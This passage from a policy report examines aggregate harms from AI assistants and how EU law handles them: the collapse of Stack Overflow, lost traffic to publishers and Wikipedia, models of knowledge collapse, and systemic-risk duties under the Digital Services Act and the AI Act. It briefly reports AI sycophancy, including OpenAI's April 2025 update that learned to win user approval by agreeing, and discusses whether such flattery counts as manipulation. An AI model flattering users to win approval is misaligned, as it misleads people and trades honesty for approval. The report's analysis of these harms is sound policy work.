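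The milder effects of sycophancy are closer to aggregate harm in the strict sense. Ibrahim and colleagues did not find them concentrated among people with weak social ties or high trust in AI, so no small vulnerable group accounts for them. An assessor would probably not restrict a product because it lowered someone's social satisfaction by 0.19 points, but Ibrahim and colleagues argue that effects this small can have meaningful consequences across hundreds of millions of users. Anvari and colleagues' objection to appeals to scale applies here, because nobody yet knows whether the effect lasts beyond three weeks or changes how people treat each other.

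Lost skill could also become an aggregate harm if most members of a profession lost it at about the same time. When one doctor gets worse at spotting problems, a colleague can still notice what that doctor missed. But if all the colleagues have relied on the same tool for years, there may be nobody left who can spot its mistakes. Trials that test individuals after a few minutes or weeks cannot show whether this is happening.

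## Assistants and the supply of public information

An assistant can give every user a good answer and still weaken the public sources that its answers depend on. Suppose a programmer gets an obscure error message. Ten years ago she might have posted a question on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, and the reply would have stayed there for anyone with the same problem. Now she asks an assistant, which may have learned the solution from old Stack Overflow posts. She saves time, but nobody else sees the exchange. If millions of programmers do the same, the site collects little about newer software, and later assistants have less to learn from. Websites funded by advertising could also decline, because readers who get their answers from an assistant don't see the adverts.

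Someone assessing a single use would record only a benefit. As with Kahn's railway, nobody chooses the combined result. There is strong evidence that AI has led people to ask fewer questions in public and click fewer links, but much less evidence that this makes the sources, and then the assistants' answers, worse.

### The decline of Stack Overflow

*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) found that weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by 16% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. This fall is relative to similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time.

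The site has since almost stopped receiving questions. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, reports just under 1,000 in September 2026, compared with about 109,000 in November 2022 and 207,000 in March 2014, the busiest month. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives totals by year:

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 2,184,000 |
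| 2020 | 1,855,000 |
| 2022 | 1,336,000 |
| 2023 | 789,000 |
| 2024 | 399,000 |
| 2025 | 109,000 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,000 |

The decline began before ChatGPT, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* points out. Newcomers often had a bad time on the site. In a sample of 968 posts by new users, 49% met obstacles such as closure, no response or unexplained negative scores. But the earlier decline was much slower. Questions fell by about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022, and at that pace the site would have received about 820,000 in 2025, more than seven times the actual number. A general loss of interest in forums is unlikely to explain the faster decline, since *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that Burtch and colleagues found a fall in questions on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release but no effect on Reddit.

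A drop in questions does not necessarily mean an equal loss of knowledge, because many of the missing questions had probably been asked before. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used AI to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions, mostly to track changes in questions about the programming language Python. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. The basic questions disappeared mainly from popular topics, on which the models had plenty of training data.

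Han and colleagues conclude that more complex knowledge persists, but the number of advanced questions can fall steeply even if they make up a larger share of a much smaller total. If their percentages hold for the whole site, advanced questions fell from about 16,000 a month to about 2,000. The people who can answer them may be leaving too. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026).

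Stack Overflow disputes claims that it is dying. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company argues that critics confuse a change in how people reach knowledge with the loss of the knowledge itself. This is a fair reply about the existing archive, which holds roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers, but that archive doesn't cover bugs in software that comes out next year.

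### Fewer visits to reference sites and publishers

Google now places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested their effect with a browser extension, which 1,065 Americans used for up to two weeks in early 2026. The extension removed the summaries for a randomly chosen group and left them in place for another. (It sent a third group to Google's chatbot-style search, but many of them dropped out or found ways round it.)

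Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 when the extension had removed it, a fall of 38% that Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. Across all searches, this is about one lost click in every ten. People with summaries did not search more often, and they were no happier with their searches.

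Because both groups searched the same web, this user-level experiment can't show whether publishers will write less as they lose readers.

Chatbots also send few readers to other websites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) reports that, in American desktop data, people went on to another website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The gap is partly because many people open ChatGPT for tasks that never needed a website, such as rewriting an email. Compared with Google, ChatGPT sent a smaller share of its referrals to sites that depend on advertising and a larger share to reference and technical sites.

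The best estimate for Wikipedia comes from *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026). Google made AI summaries standard in the United States in May 2024 and later in Germany and France, so the paper compares search visits to about 500,000 English articles with visits to the same articles in German and in French. English visits fell by about 5% relative to either, or roughly 100 million a month. The effect on people who saw a summary was probably larger, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. The finding would be in doubt if something other than the summaries had pushed the language editions apart by half as much as their largest divergence before the summaries arrived.

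The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024, according to the Pew Research Center. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* explains that the Foundation missed the fall at first because bots posing as people had caused a surge of visits from Brazil. The 8% figure has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the fall AI caused.

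The Wikimedia Foundation warns in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors* that fewer visits may lead to fewer volunteers and donors. So far, there is little sign of a decline in editing. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that popular, recent articles resembling ChatGPT's output lost more readers than other articles did after ChatGPT's release. The study found weaker evidence that people also edited those articles less.

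Commercial publishers report much larger losses. Figures from the analytics company Chartbeat show that visits from Google Search to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% between July 2025 and July 2026, twice as steep a fall as the year before (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). Ziff Davis, a large publisher, put its own fall at about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). The owner of the Daily Mail told Britain's competition authority that click-through rates had dropped by as much as 89%, but that is a worst case from a company with an interest in the outcome.

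Total readership has also fallen, though the cause is harder to identify. A chart in Flynn and Fischer (2026), *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, shows American visits to top news sites falling from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. The presidential election in November 2024 exaggerates the drop. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, adds that publishers had been losing direct visits for some time, and does not consider AI the root cause. The losses lead to job cuts. The German publisher Bauer announced in April 2026 that it would close a digital subsidiary with 160 staff, citing three pressures, one of which included AI Overviews.

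### A model of knowledge collapse

The term "knowledge collapse" comes from Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, where it means the narrowing of what people know as they rely on models whose answers cluster around common ideas. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use it for a different process, in which people stop making the effort to learn.

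In the model, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. An investor needs general knowledge, such as how bonds work, and knowledge of their own situation, such as when they will need the money. People acquire both through the same effort. Understanding their own situation benefits them directly, but whatever they add to general knowledge mostly benefits others, so they ignore it when they decide how much effort to make. The AI gives personal advice and adds nothing to general knowledge. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes.

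Let *X* be the present stock of general knowledge, measured by its precision (the higher *X* is, the smaller the typical error). Let *N* be what people's efforts add to it in one period, and *c* the amount by which the world changes. Then:

1 / (next period's stock) = 1 / (*X* + *N*) + *c*

Suppose *c* is 0.1 and the stock is 5. People must add 5 in each period to keep it there, because 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 1/5. If they come to rely on AI and add only 2 in each period, the stock falls to about 4.1 in the next period and eventually settles near 3.6. But people may add even less as the stock falls, because knowing your own situation is less useful when general knowledge is poor. The stock would then fall further.

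How far general knowledge falls depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. If a 1% cut in the reward reduces effort by less than 4%, general knowledge settles at a lower level but survives. If effort responds more strongly, there is a tipping point, above which general knowledge moves towards a high level and below which it falls to zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and past a certain accuracy the high level no longer exists, so general knowledge collapses wherever it started. Even excellent personal advice is then worthless, because in the model such advice has no value without general knowledge.

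Better sharing of what people learn always helps, because each person's effort then adds more to shared knowledge. The other remedy is to make the AI less accurate. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the paper, describes a temporary moratorium on such AI while people rebuild that knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. The moratorium works only if enough general knowledge remains for learning to recover. Reducing accuracy would also be hard to defend in practice, because a medical assistant that gave deliberately worse advice would immediately harm identifiable patients to prevent a later loss spread across many people.

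The analysis is purely theoretical, and Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure how strongly effort responds to the reward. A response of 4 is large, because a 10% cut in the reward would reduce effort by about a third. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model leaves out older people who pass on what they know, since each generation is identical and completely replaces the last. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel (2026) also argues that catastrophe is not guaranteed, and favours better pooling of validated human knowledge.

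The most doubtful assumption may be that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension, where the stock of general knowledge never reaches zero, although more accurate personal advice still lowers it. They also accept that AI can make real discoveries where software can check the results, as in mathematical proofs. This partly applies to programming, because an assistant can test code by running it. It could therefore find the fix for a new bug without a forum, but other people would benefit only if somebody published it.

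### Training on synthetic text

As people write less in public and models write more, developers may end up training new models on the output of old ones. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) credits Shumailov and colleagues with first formalising the resulting decline in performance, known as model collapse. One cause is sampling. If a fact appears in one document in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 documents has about a 37% chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample never learns the fact, so it can't pass it on to the next model.

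Keeping human text in the training data limits the damage from model collapse, because each new model can still learn rare facts from it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies in which synthetic text made training more efficient when it supplemented real data, but could worsen performance when models wrote all of the training text. Model collapse is therefore a reason to preserve human writing, though old writing does not supply new facts.

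### What could replace the lost visits and contributions

AI companies can pay for what they use. OpenAI has had a partnership with Stack Overflow since 2024, and *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) mentions licensing pilots and payment tests at Google. But the sums can be modest. PPC Land reports that Reddit earned $36 million from data licensing in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising. Agarwal and Sen add that small publishers have little bargaining power, and that a licence fee does not bring the subscribers a publisher might have won from its visitors. It is also unclear whether money can replace volunteers, who answered questions on Stack Overflow without being paid.

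AI can also send people towards a source. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study by Zhang and colleagues in which AI Overviews increased the number of comments and commenters in Reddit communities, perhaps because the summaries often link to Reddit. Assistants could also make contributing easier by turning a programmer's private fix into a clear public explanation. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated posts soon after ChatGPT appeared, so its figures are a poor guide to how often people contribute this way on other sites.

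Users' gains should be counted too. A beginner who once waited for a reply, or saw the question closed, now gets help in seconds. Agarwal and Sen's participants were no more satisfied with AI Overviews, but programmers who left Stack Overflow for an assistant presumably found it better. These gains are immediate, while the loss, worse answers in future, is still a prediction, because none of these studies tests whether assistants' answers have deteriorated as public contributions fell. Researchers could test this by comparing how well assistants handle software released before and after forum activity fell, while allowing for improvements in the models.

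## The Digital Services Act: duties triggered by the number of users

The Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, is the most obvious counterexample to the fourth premise of the case against risk tiers, which is that no other legal duty covers aggregate harm. The Act imposes extra duties on an online service once it has enough users, so a feed in the lowest tier of the AI Act can be among the most closely supervised services in Europe. Companies with services that large must look for "systemic risks", a term that has a different meaning in the AI Act.

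### How the duties work

The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. According to Recital 76, in the text published by the Council of the EU, the reason for the threshold is that the risks of such a widely used service may have a "disproportionate impact". Anyone who sees or hears content on the service during the month counts as a user, even without an account. Companies report their own numbers, and the European Commission then designates services that reach the threshold as very large online platforms, such as social networks or marketplaces, or very large online search engines. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company.

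Under Article 34, the company must assess the systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of its service. It must do this at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks fall into four groups:

- illegal content
- fundamental rights, including media pluralism and the rights of the child
- civic discourse, elections and public security
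- gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's wellbeing

The Digital Services Act requires companies to examine their recommender systems regardless of the provider's intended purpose, which decides whether a system falls under Annex III of the AI Act. Recital 84 of the Digital Services Act extends the assessment to lawful content that contributes to a risk. Recital 79 suggests that companies consider how many people an effect could reach and how hard it would be to reverse, so an assessor who follows it has to consider users as a group.

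Article 35 requires the company to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks. These may include redesigning the service or changing how it ranks posts, but the company must consider the effect on fundamental rights, particularly freedom of expression. Article 38 also requires it to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not profile users. A chronological feed would qualify, though the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X give little reason to expect it to reduce affective polarisation.

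Each year the company must also pay for an independent audit of whether it has met its obligations. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the company has a month to set out what it will do, and must justify any decision not to follow a recommendation.

### Which harms the wording covers

Article 34 covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", with no minimum level of severity. The clause on wellbeing refers to "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being". Because that clause requires serious harm and refers to one person, a feed that wastes two minutes of each user's day probably falls outside it, however large the total.

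| Harm | Closest risk in Article 34 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| A distorted election | Electoral processes | Good, however little the service affects each voter |
| Affective polarisation | Civic discourse | Probably good, though the Act does not define the term |
| Severe crises among a few users | Wellbeing | Good |
| Compulsive use | Wellbeing; recital 83 mentions "behavioural addictions" | Good if the consequences for the user are serious |
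| Publishers' loss of readers | Media pluralism | Fair |
| A little wasted time for every user | Wellbeing | Poor |
| Gradual loss of skill | None obvious | Poor |

The fourth premise is therefore wrong about polarisation and elections for feeds above the threshold. A legal duty covers these effects even when they are minor for each person, though critics can still argue that the duty achieves little.

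### What platforms' risk assessments measure

Platforms published a second round of risk assessments in November 2025. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), a review by two networks of civil liberties and pro-democracy groups, examines how the assessments for Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, LinkedIn, TikTok and X dealt with civic discourse and elections. It finds that none of the assessments included indicators of polarisation. They also left out how varied the political content in users' feeds was and how much the platforms' ranking amplified it. The companies listed many countermeasures but gave no baselines, so outsiders cannot tell whether a measure worked or whether another would have worked better.

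Most of the companies attributed the risks to "bad actors", such as foreign governments and networks of fake accounts, and treated their own ranking systems as neutral tools that others might misuse. LinkedIn, X and TikTok were partial exceptions. LinkedIn considered whether its design could make harm worse, but largely concluded that its professional character reduced the risk. X was more open than its rivals about selective exposure, where people see mainly views they already share. TikTok acknowledged that content can spread very fast on its service, but disclosed no negative findings and provided no empirical study. In an earlier review of the first published assessments, Liberties and EPD found even less than they had expected about how recommender systems affect public debate.

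Liberties and EPD campaign on these issues and set the benchmarks they used to score the companies, so their scores are open to argument. But the absence of a published polarisation figure is a factual finding. Companies may still have such figures in internal research or have given some to the Commission. The review also did not cover wellbeing, so it does not show what companies wrote about attention.

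Platforms could measure more than this. Meta's 2020 election studies measured affective polarisation among tens of thousands of users, and the results were favourable to the company. Repeating such an experiment every year would at least give regulators a figure to track, though it would still miss spillover from the users studied to other people.

Regulators have not demanded such measurements. The Commission and the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, published an overview of the first assessments. According to Liberties and EPD, both bodies expressly declined to use it to give guidance on compliance or to evaluate what the companies had done. Liberties and EPD want the Commission to set core indicators that every platform must report.

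### Researchers' access to data

Article 40 lets outside researchers check on a platform using its own data. They must first apply to a national regulator to become "vetted", which requires them to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The regulator then asks the platform for the data. The platform has 15 days to request changes, and only on the grounds that it does not have the data or that access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

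AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based campaign group, is using this access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews undermine media pluralism by taking clicks away from news sites, according to *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026).

The right covers data, so researchers cannot use it to make a platform run an experiment. They could still learn about effects that user-level experiments miss. If a platform changed its ranking in one country several months before another, researchers with data from both could compare the two populations, much as Braghieri and colleagues did with colleges. However, parallel trends are harder to establish for two countries than for hundreds of colleges.

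### Enforcement on feed design

The Commission begins a case by opening formal proceedings. If it suspects a breach after investigating, it sends the company preliminary findings, to which the company can reply. Only a final decision establishes that the company broke the law, and that decision can include a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A company can also end a case by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding without finding a breach.

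| Date | Company | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | X | Illegal content, civic discourse, researchers' access, deceptive design | Proceedings opened |
| August 2024 | TikTok | Rewards for watching videos on TikTok Lite | Binding commitment to withdraw them |
| December 2024 | TikTok | Election risks | Proceedings opened |
| December 2025 | X | Blue checkmarks, advertising records, researchers' access | Decision and €120 million fine |
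| February 2026 | TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary finding |
| November 2026 | TikTok | "Rabbit holes" in the For You feed | Preliminary finding |

The case against X was the first under the Act. ISD's *Policy Digest #14* (2024) lists the case's original subjects, including X's measures against information manipulation and risks to civic discourse. The fine two years later concerned transparency and misleading design, not the effect of X's ranking on public debate. *Rights to Political Participation and Free Elections*, a textbook chapter, records the opening of the TikTok case on elections.

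The Commission went further on addictive design on 6 February 2026, when it preliminarily found that features such as infinite scroll, which keeps supplying new videos, could put TikTok's users into "autopilot mode". It suggested that TikTok change its app's design. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

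The second finding, which Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reported on 6 November, is about ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* attributes the "rabbit hole effect" to TikTok's recommender system. *C’est quoi ces « rabbit holes » dans lesquels TikTok enferme ses utilisateurs* (Loupia, 2026) gives the example of someone who presses "not interested" under a weight-loss video but may keep receiving more on the same subject. According to Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, the Commission was particularly concerned about young people and vulnerable adults who repeatedly see content that can damage their mental health. She welcomes the finding but wants binding rules on design instead of changes won one case at a time.

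Both findings concern effects that accumulate in one user, so the Commission can make its case without adding them up across the population. A remedy could still have wider effects. TikTok might remove infinite scroll for everyone, which would save a little time for tens of millions of people who were never at risk of serious harm. The Commission has no comparable finding for polarisation, where no individual victim stands out.

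### ChatGPT becomes a very large online search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, the first AI chatbot designated under the Act. OpenAI had reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold. The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) dates this figure to the six months to March 2026. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) gives a figure of 120.4 million for the previous six months.

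Lawyers disagreed about whether a chatbot can be a search engine. The Act defines one as a service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT clearly meets this definition when it searches the web. Some sites block ChatGPT, but Google does not index everything either, and "in any format" can include a prose answer. A recital of the AI Act also describes chatbots that work as search engines.

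Their argument is weaker when ChatGPT answers from its training alone, because it is then not searching websites in any ordinary sense. They say that the model stores knowledge from much of the internet and meets the same need as a search engine, but if meeting a need for information were enough, an encyclopedia might qualify too. Before the designation, the law professor Joan Barata raised a more basic objection. He told Tech Policy Press that ChatGPT did not seem to fit any of the Act's three main categories, which cover services that transmit, temporarily store or host other people's information.

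The European Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform. Lorente and Gardhouse think it is partly one, because users can build and share custom versions. But Stan (2026) points out in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that platforms generally aren't liable for what their users upload, so the label would have implied that ChatGPT's answers were somebody else's content. In *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the Commission settled on "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine".

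### How far the duties reach beyond search

Stan, drawing on a report by Politico, writes that the Act should apply when a user asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but may not apply when the user then discusses whom to vote for. The second conversation is more likely to change a vote, so the boundary could leave out much of what worries critics of assistants. It could also leave out flattery and conversations with people in a mental health crisis, since these often involve no search.

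Vermeulen and Lemoine, who argued three years earlier for designating ChatGPT, think Article 34 may cover the chat function because it applies to a service "and its related systems". The Commission's announcement likewise mentions powers to investigate "any related system", but only "where applicable". MLex, a regulatory news service, reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two.

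Even the narrow reading would help address some harms. OpenAI would have to assess how ChatGPT selects and cites sources, which affects how many readers news sites get. Vetted researchers could request data on this and look for shared errors by comparing the sources ChatGPT shows to many people who ask about the same subject.

OpenAI must comply by January 2027, so it has not yet had to produce an assessment under these rules. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, expects the duty to assess new features before launch to be especially demanding for AI companies because their models change so often. For example, if the duty had applied to OpenAI in April 2025, the company would have had to assess its sycophantic GPT-4o update in advance only if the update counted as a new feature likely to have a critical impact, and OpenAI had not expected such an impact.

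No company had publicly challenged its designation when the Commission announced it, and no challenge by OpenAI appears to have followed by early December.

### Objections and replies

Critics complain that the Act's terms are vague. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* notes that the Act has no general definition of systemic risk, only the categories in Article 34. But after workshops and other activities with researchers, Marsh (2024) concluded in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act* that many of the researchers' difficulties were practical rather than conceptual, and that they could still identify possible cases of systemic risk. The European Commission has also filled in some detail, notably on elections in its *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024). Broad wording also has an advantage,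 since a list of risky technologies written in 2022 would probably have left out ChatGPT.

Self-assessment is a more serious weakness. A company that documents a harm gives the Commission evidence against itself and takes on a duty to act, so it has a reason not to look hard for harms. Defenders answer that only the company has the data and understands its ranking, and that auditors, researchers and the Commission can check its work. The Commission can require a platform to explain how it tested its recommender systems, and platforms must keep the documents behind each assessment for at least three years. These checks work best when there is a claim to verify, and an auditor can hardly test a polarisation estimate that the company never made.

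The user threshold has gaps too. The Commission counts each service's users separately across the EU. An app used by everyone in Sweden, about 10.6 million people, would fall far short of the 45 million threshold. A language model built into a hundred smaller apps could give the same mistaken advice to more people than ChatGPT reaches, without any of those apps reaching the threshold. Legislators accepted such gaps in return for a rule that is simple to apply and spares small companies the cost of audits.

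The hardest problem is deciding when a small, lawful effect requires action. Suppose a platform found that a less divisive ranking would narrow its users' thermometer gap by 1.5 points, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. Article 34 covers "any" negative effect on civic discourse, but the Act does not specify which alternative feed the company should compare its own with, or how large the effect must be before proportionate mitigation has to include a new ranking.

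A fixed limit might be worse, because it would push platforms to demote lawful political argument whenever their polarisation figures approached it. The proportionality requirement lets the Commission weigh such harms case by case. Until the Commission or a court does so, a platform can acknowledge a small effect on civic discourse and still conclude that it need not change its feed.

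## Systemic risk in the AI Act and in companies' safety frameworks

The Digital Services Act may not cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web, and it misses a language model that reaches people through many small apps. Both gaps could be filled by the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a term that Act defines in its own way. Since 2 August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

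These duties apply whatever the model's intended purpose, so having no listed use doesn't exempt an assistant. They do little about feeds, because a model that only ranks posts can't perform the wide range of tasks required to count as general-purpose.

### The definition, clause by clause

Article 3(65) of the AI Act (European Commission edition) defines systemic risk. The table applies each part of the definition to a slight political slant in a popular assistant.

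| Wording | Meaning | Does the slant fit? |
|---|---|---|
| "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models | The risk comes from abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models | Doubtful, because weaker models can have the same slant |
| "significant impact on the Union market" | The effect on the EU is large | Arguable |
| "due to their reach", or due to negative effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | Either wide use or actual or foreseeable harm can account for the impact | Yes, through reach |
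| "propagated at scale across the value chain" | The risk can spread through products built on the model | Yes, if other companies build on it |

Under the first row, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, so a slant that an older and cheaper model shares does not qualify, however many people receive it. But under Recital 111, a model should count as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or" a significant impact on the market due to its reach. Reach can therefore substitute for capability under the recital but not under the definition.

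The same slant would do the same harm in a mediocre model that came free with every phone. A critic could try to reconcile the definition with the recital by attributing an assistant's wide use to its capabilities, but that stretches the word "specific". The recital is also not binding, unlike the definition.

### Computing power and user counts

Under Article 51, a model falls under these rules if it has high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications). A computer performing a billion billion of these per second would need about 116 days to reach that total.

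The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent in capabilities or impact. Annex XIII, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, gives seven criteria for this. Five concern the model itself, such as its size, training data and test results, and two concern its reach. One of these two is whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the market, which the Act presumes if the developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The other is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold.

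Growth in users can therefore help bring a model under stricter duties, whereas it can't raise a system's tier under the Act's use-based rules. But the business figure is a crude measure of how many people a model affects. A model offered to 10,000 dental practices reaches that figure, while a model behind a single app with 40 million users does not, so the Commission would have to rely on the last criterion for the app's model.

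User counts hardly affect whether the models behind the best-known assistants are covered, because those models exceed the computing threshold anyway. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* includes a statement in which the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years. For aggregate harm, it matters more which risks a developer has to examine once its model is covered.

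### What the Code of Practice requires

That guidance is the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary and is one way for companies to show that they comply with the Act.

Signatories must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents
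- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

They must also compile a longer list of risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Code gives examples that they "will draw upon", including risks to public mental health, non-discrimination, freedom of expression and information, and democratic processes, as well as risks from false content. It also names possible sources of risk, such as discriminatory bias, a tendency to produce misinformation, and the number of people who use the model.

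A developer that follows the Code therefore can't ignore slant or flattery just because they are missing from the list of four. But it has to treat a risk from the longer list as systemic only if the risk has three "essential characteristics", which repeat the definition in Article 3(65). The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Whether the risk grows with reach is only a "contributing" characteristic, alongside others such as speed and irreversibility.

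Suppose a developer finds that its assistant slightly favours one political party. It lists this bias as a risk to democratic processes and notes that 50 million Europeans use the assistant. It then observes that much weaker models have the same bias, concludes that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities, and assesses it no further. The Code arguably permits this. A regulator could respond by citing the Code's precautionary principle, under which signatories should consider current adoption rates when identifying systemic risks, particularly where the scientific evidence is incomplete.

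### Whether slant and flattery count as manipulation

Signatories must assess harmful manipulation in every case, so the essential characteristics would not matter if slant or flattery already counted as harmful manipulation. The Code defines it as the risk that a model enables "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, "by targeting large populations" or important decision-makers. The distortion works through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, particularly over several exchanges and where people can't reasonably detect the influence.

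A company that secretly told its chatbot to argue against basic income, as researchers did in the eight-week experiment, would fit this description well because it would have a strategy and a target. Yet the experiment found almost no effect on opinion. An unplanned political lean might change more opinions in total, but it fits the description badly because nobody chose the distortion or aimed it at anyone.

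Flattery is harder to classify. OpenAI did not intend its April 2025 update to distort anyone's beliefs, but part of the training rewarded answers that users liked, and a model that has learned to win approval by agreeing might loosely count as strategic. The effect also builds up over several exchanges, often without users noticing. The Code says that doubts about its list of risks should be settled in good faith, based on the probability and severity of harm, which leaves a regulator some discretion. But "strategic" and "targeting" most naturally describe somebody's plan, so ordinary flattery probably belongs on the longer list, under public mental health. There, the developer can again argue that weaker models flatter people too.

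### A proposal to count a model's users

*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for taking reach seriously. The study, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, describes harm that arises from ordinary use, with no malicious user and no dangerous capability. An assistant influences what information people see and how it is framed, which gradually affects what each user knows and believes. When a great many people use the same model, these individual effects add up.

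They give four examples. A model that tends to argue against AI regulation could sway public debate. One that relies on gender stereotypes in creative writing could reinforce prejudice in an area that the Act's rules on hiring and lending don't cover. A model that mostly reflects American norms could make other cultures more alike and serve their members less well. Wrong answers about climate change could leave many users with the same misconception.

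Röttger and colleagues accept that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes. But they argue that the risks of advanced capabilities are uncertain, whereas those from reach "are almost certainly materialising right now". They cite no measurements of this. Audits have found slants in real assistants, but experiments on persuasion have mostly tested slants that researchers introduced deliberately, so the size of the effect in everyday use is unknown.

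Their proposal is to count the people who interact directly with a model. Each month, companies that offer access to models would report three numbers for each one:

- registered users who sent it more than *N* requests through an app or website
- internet addresses that did so without registering
- customers who did so through an API, the connection that lets other software use the model

Regulators would set *N* high enough to leave out people who tried the model once. They would then add up the reports from every company that offers the same model. An API customer may be an app with a million users, so the app's operator would have to report those users too. The total would count some people twice, but Röttger and colleagues expect this to matter little.

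Röttger and colleagues propose two thresholds. A company would start reporting once it had perhaps a few thousand users, which they expect would bring in hundreds of companies. Reach would count towards a model's systemic risk only once the model had millions of users across all companies. Nobody yet knows how users are distributed among models, so companies would report for several months before regulators settled the exact figures. They reject easier measures because downloads and online mentions reflect popularity rather than use, and people who answer surveys rarely know which version of a model they are talking to.

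Counting a model's users across all the apps that run on it would close one of the gaps in the Digital Services Act. If a hundred apps with 500,000 European users each ran on one model, none would come near the Act's threshold of 45 million, but the model's total would be about 50 million.

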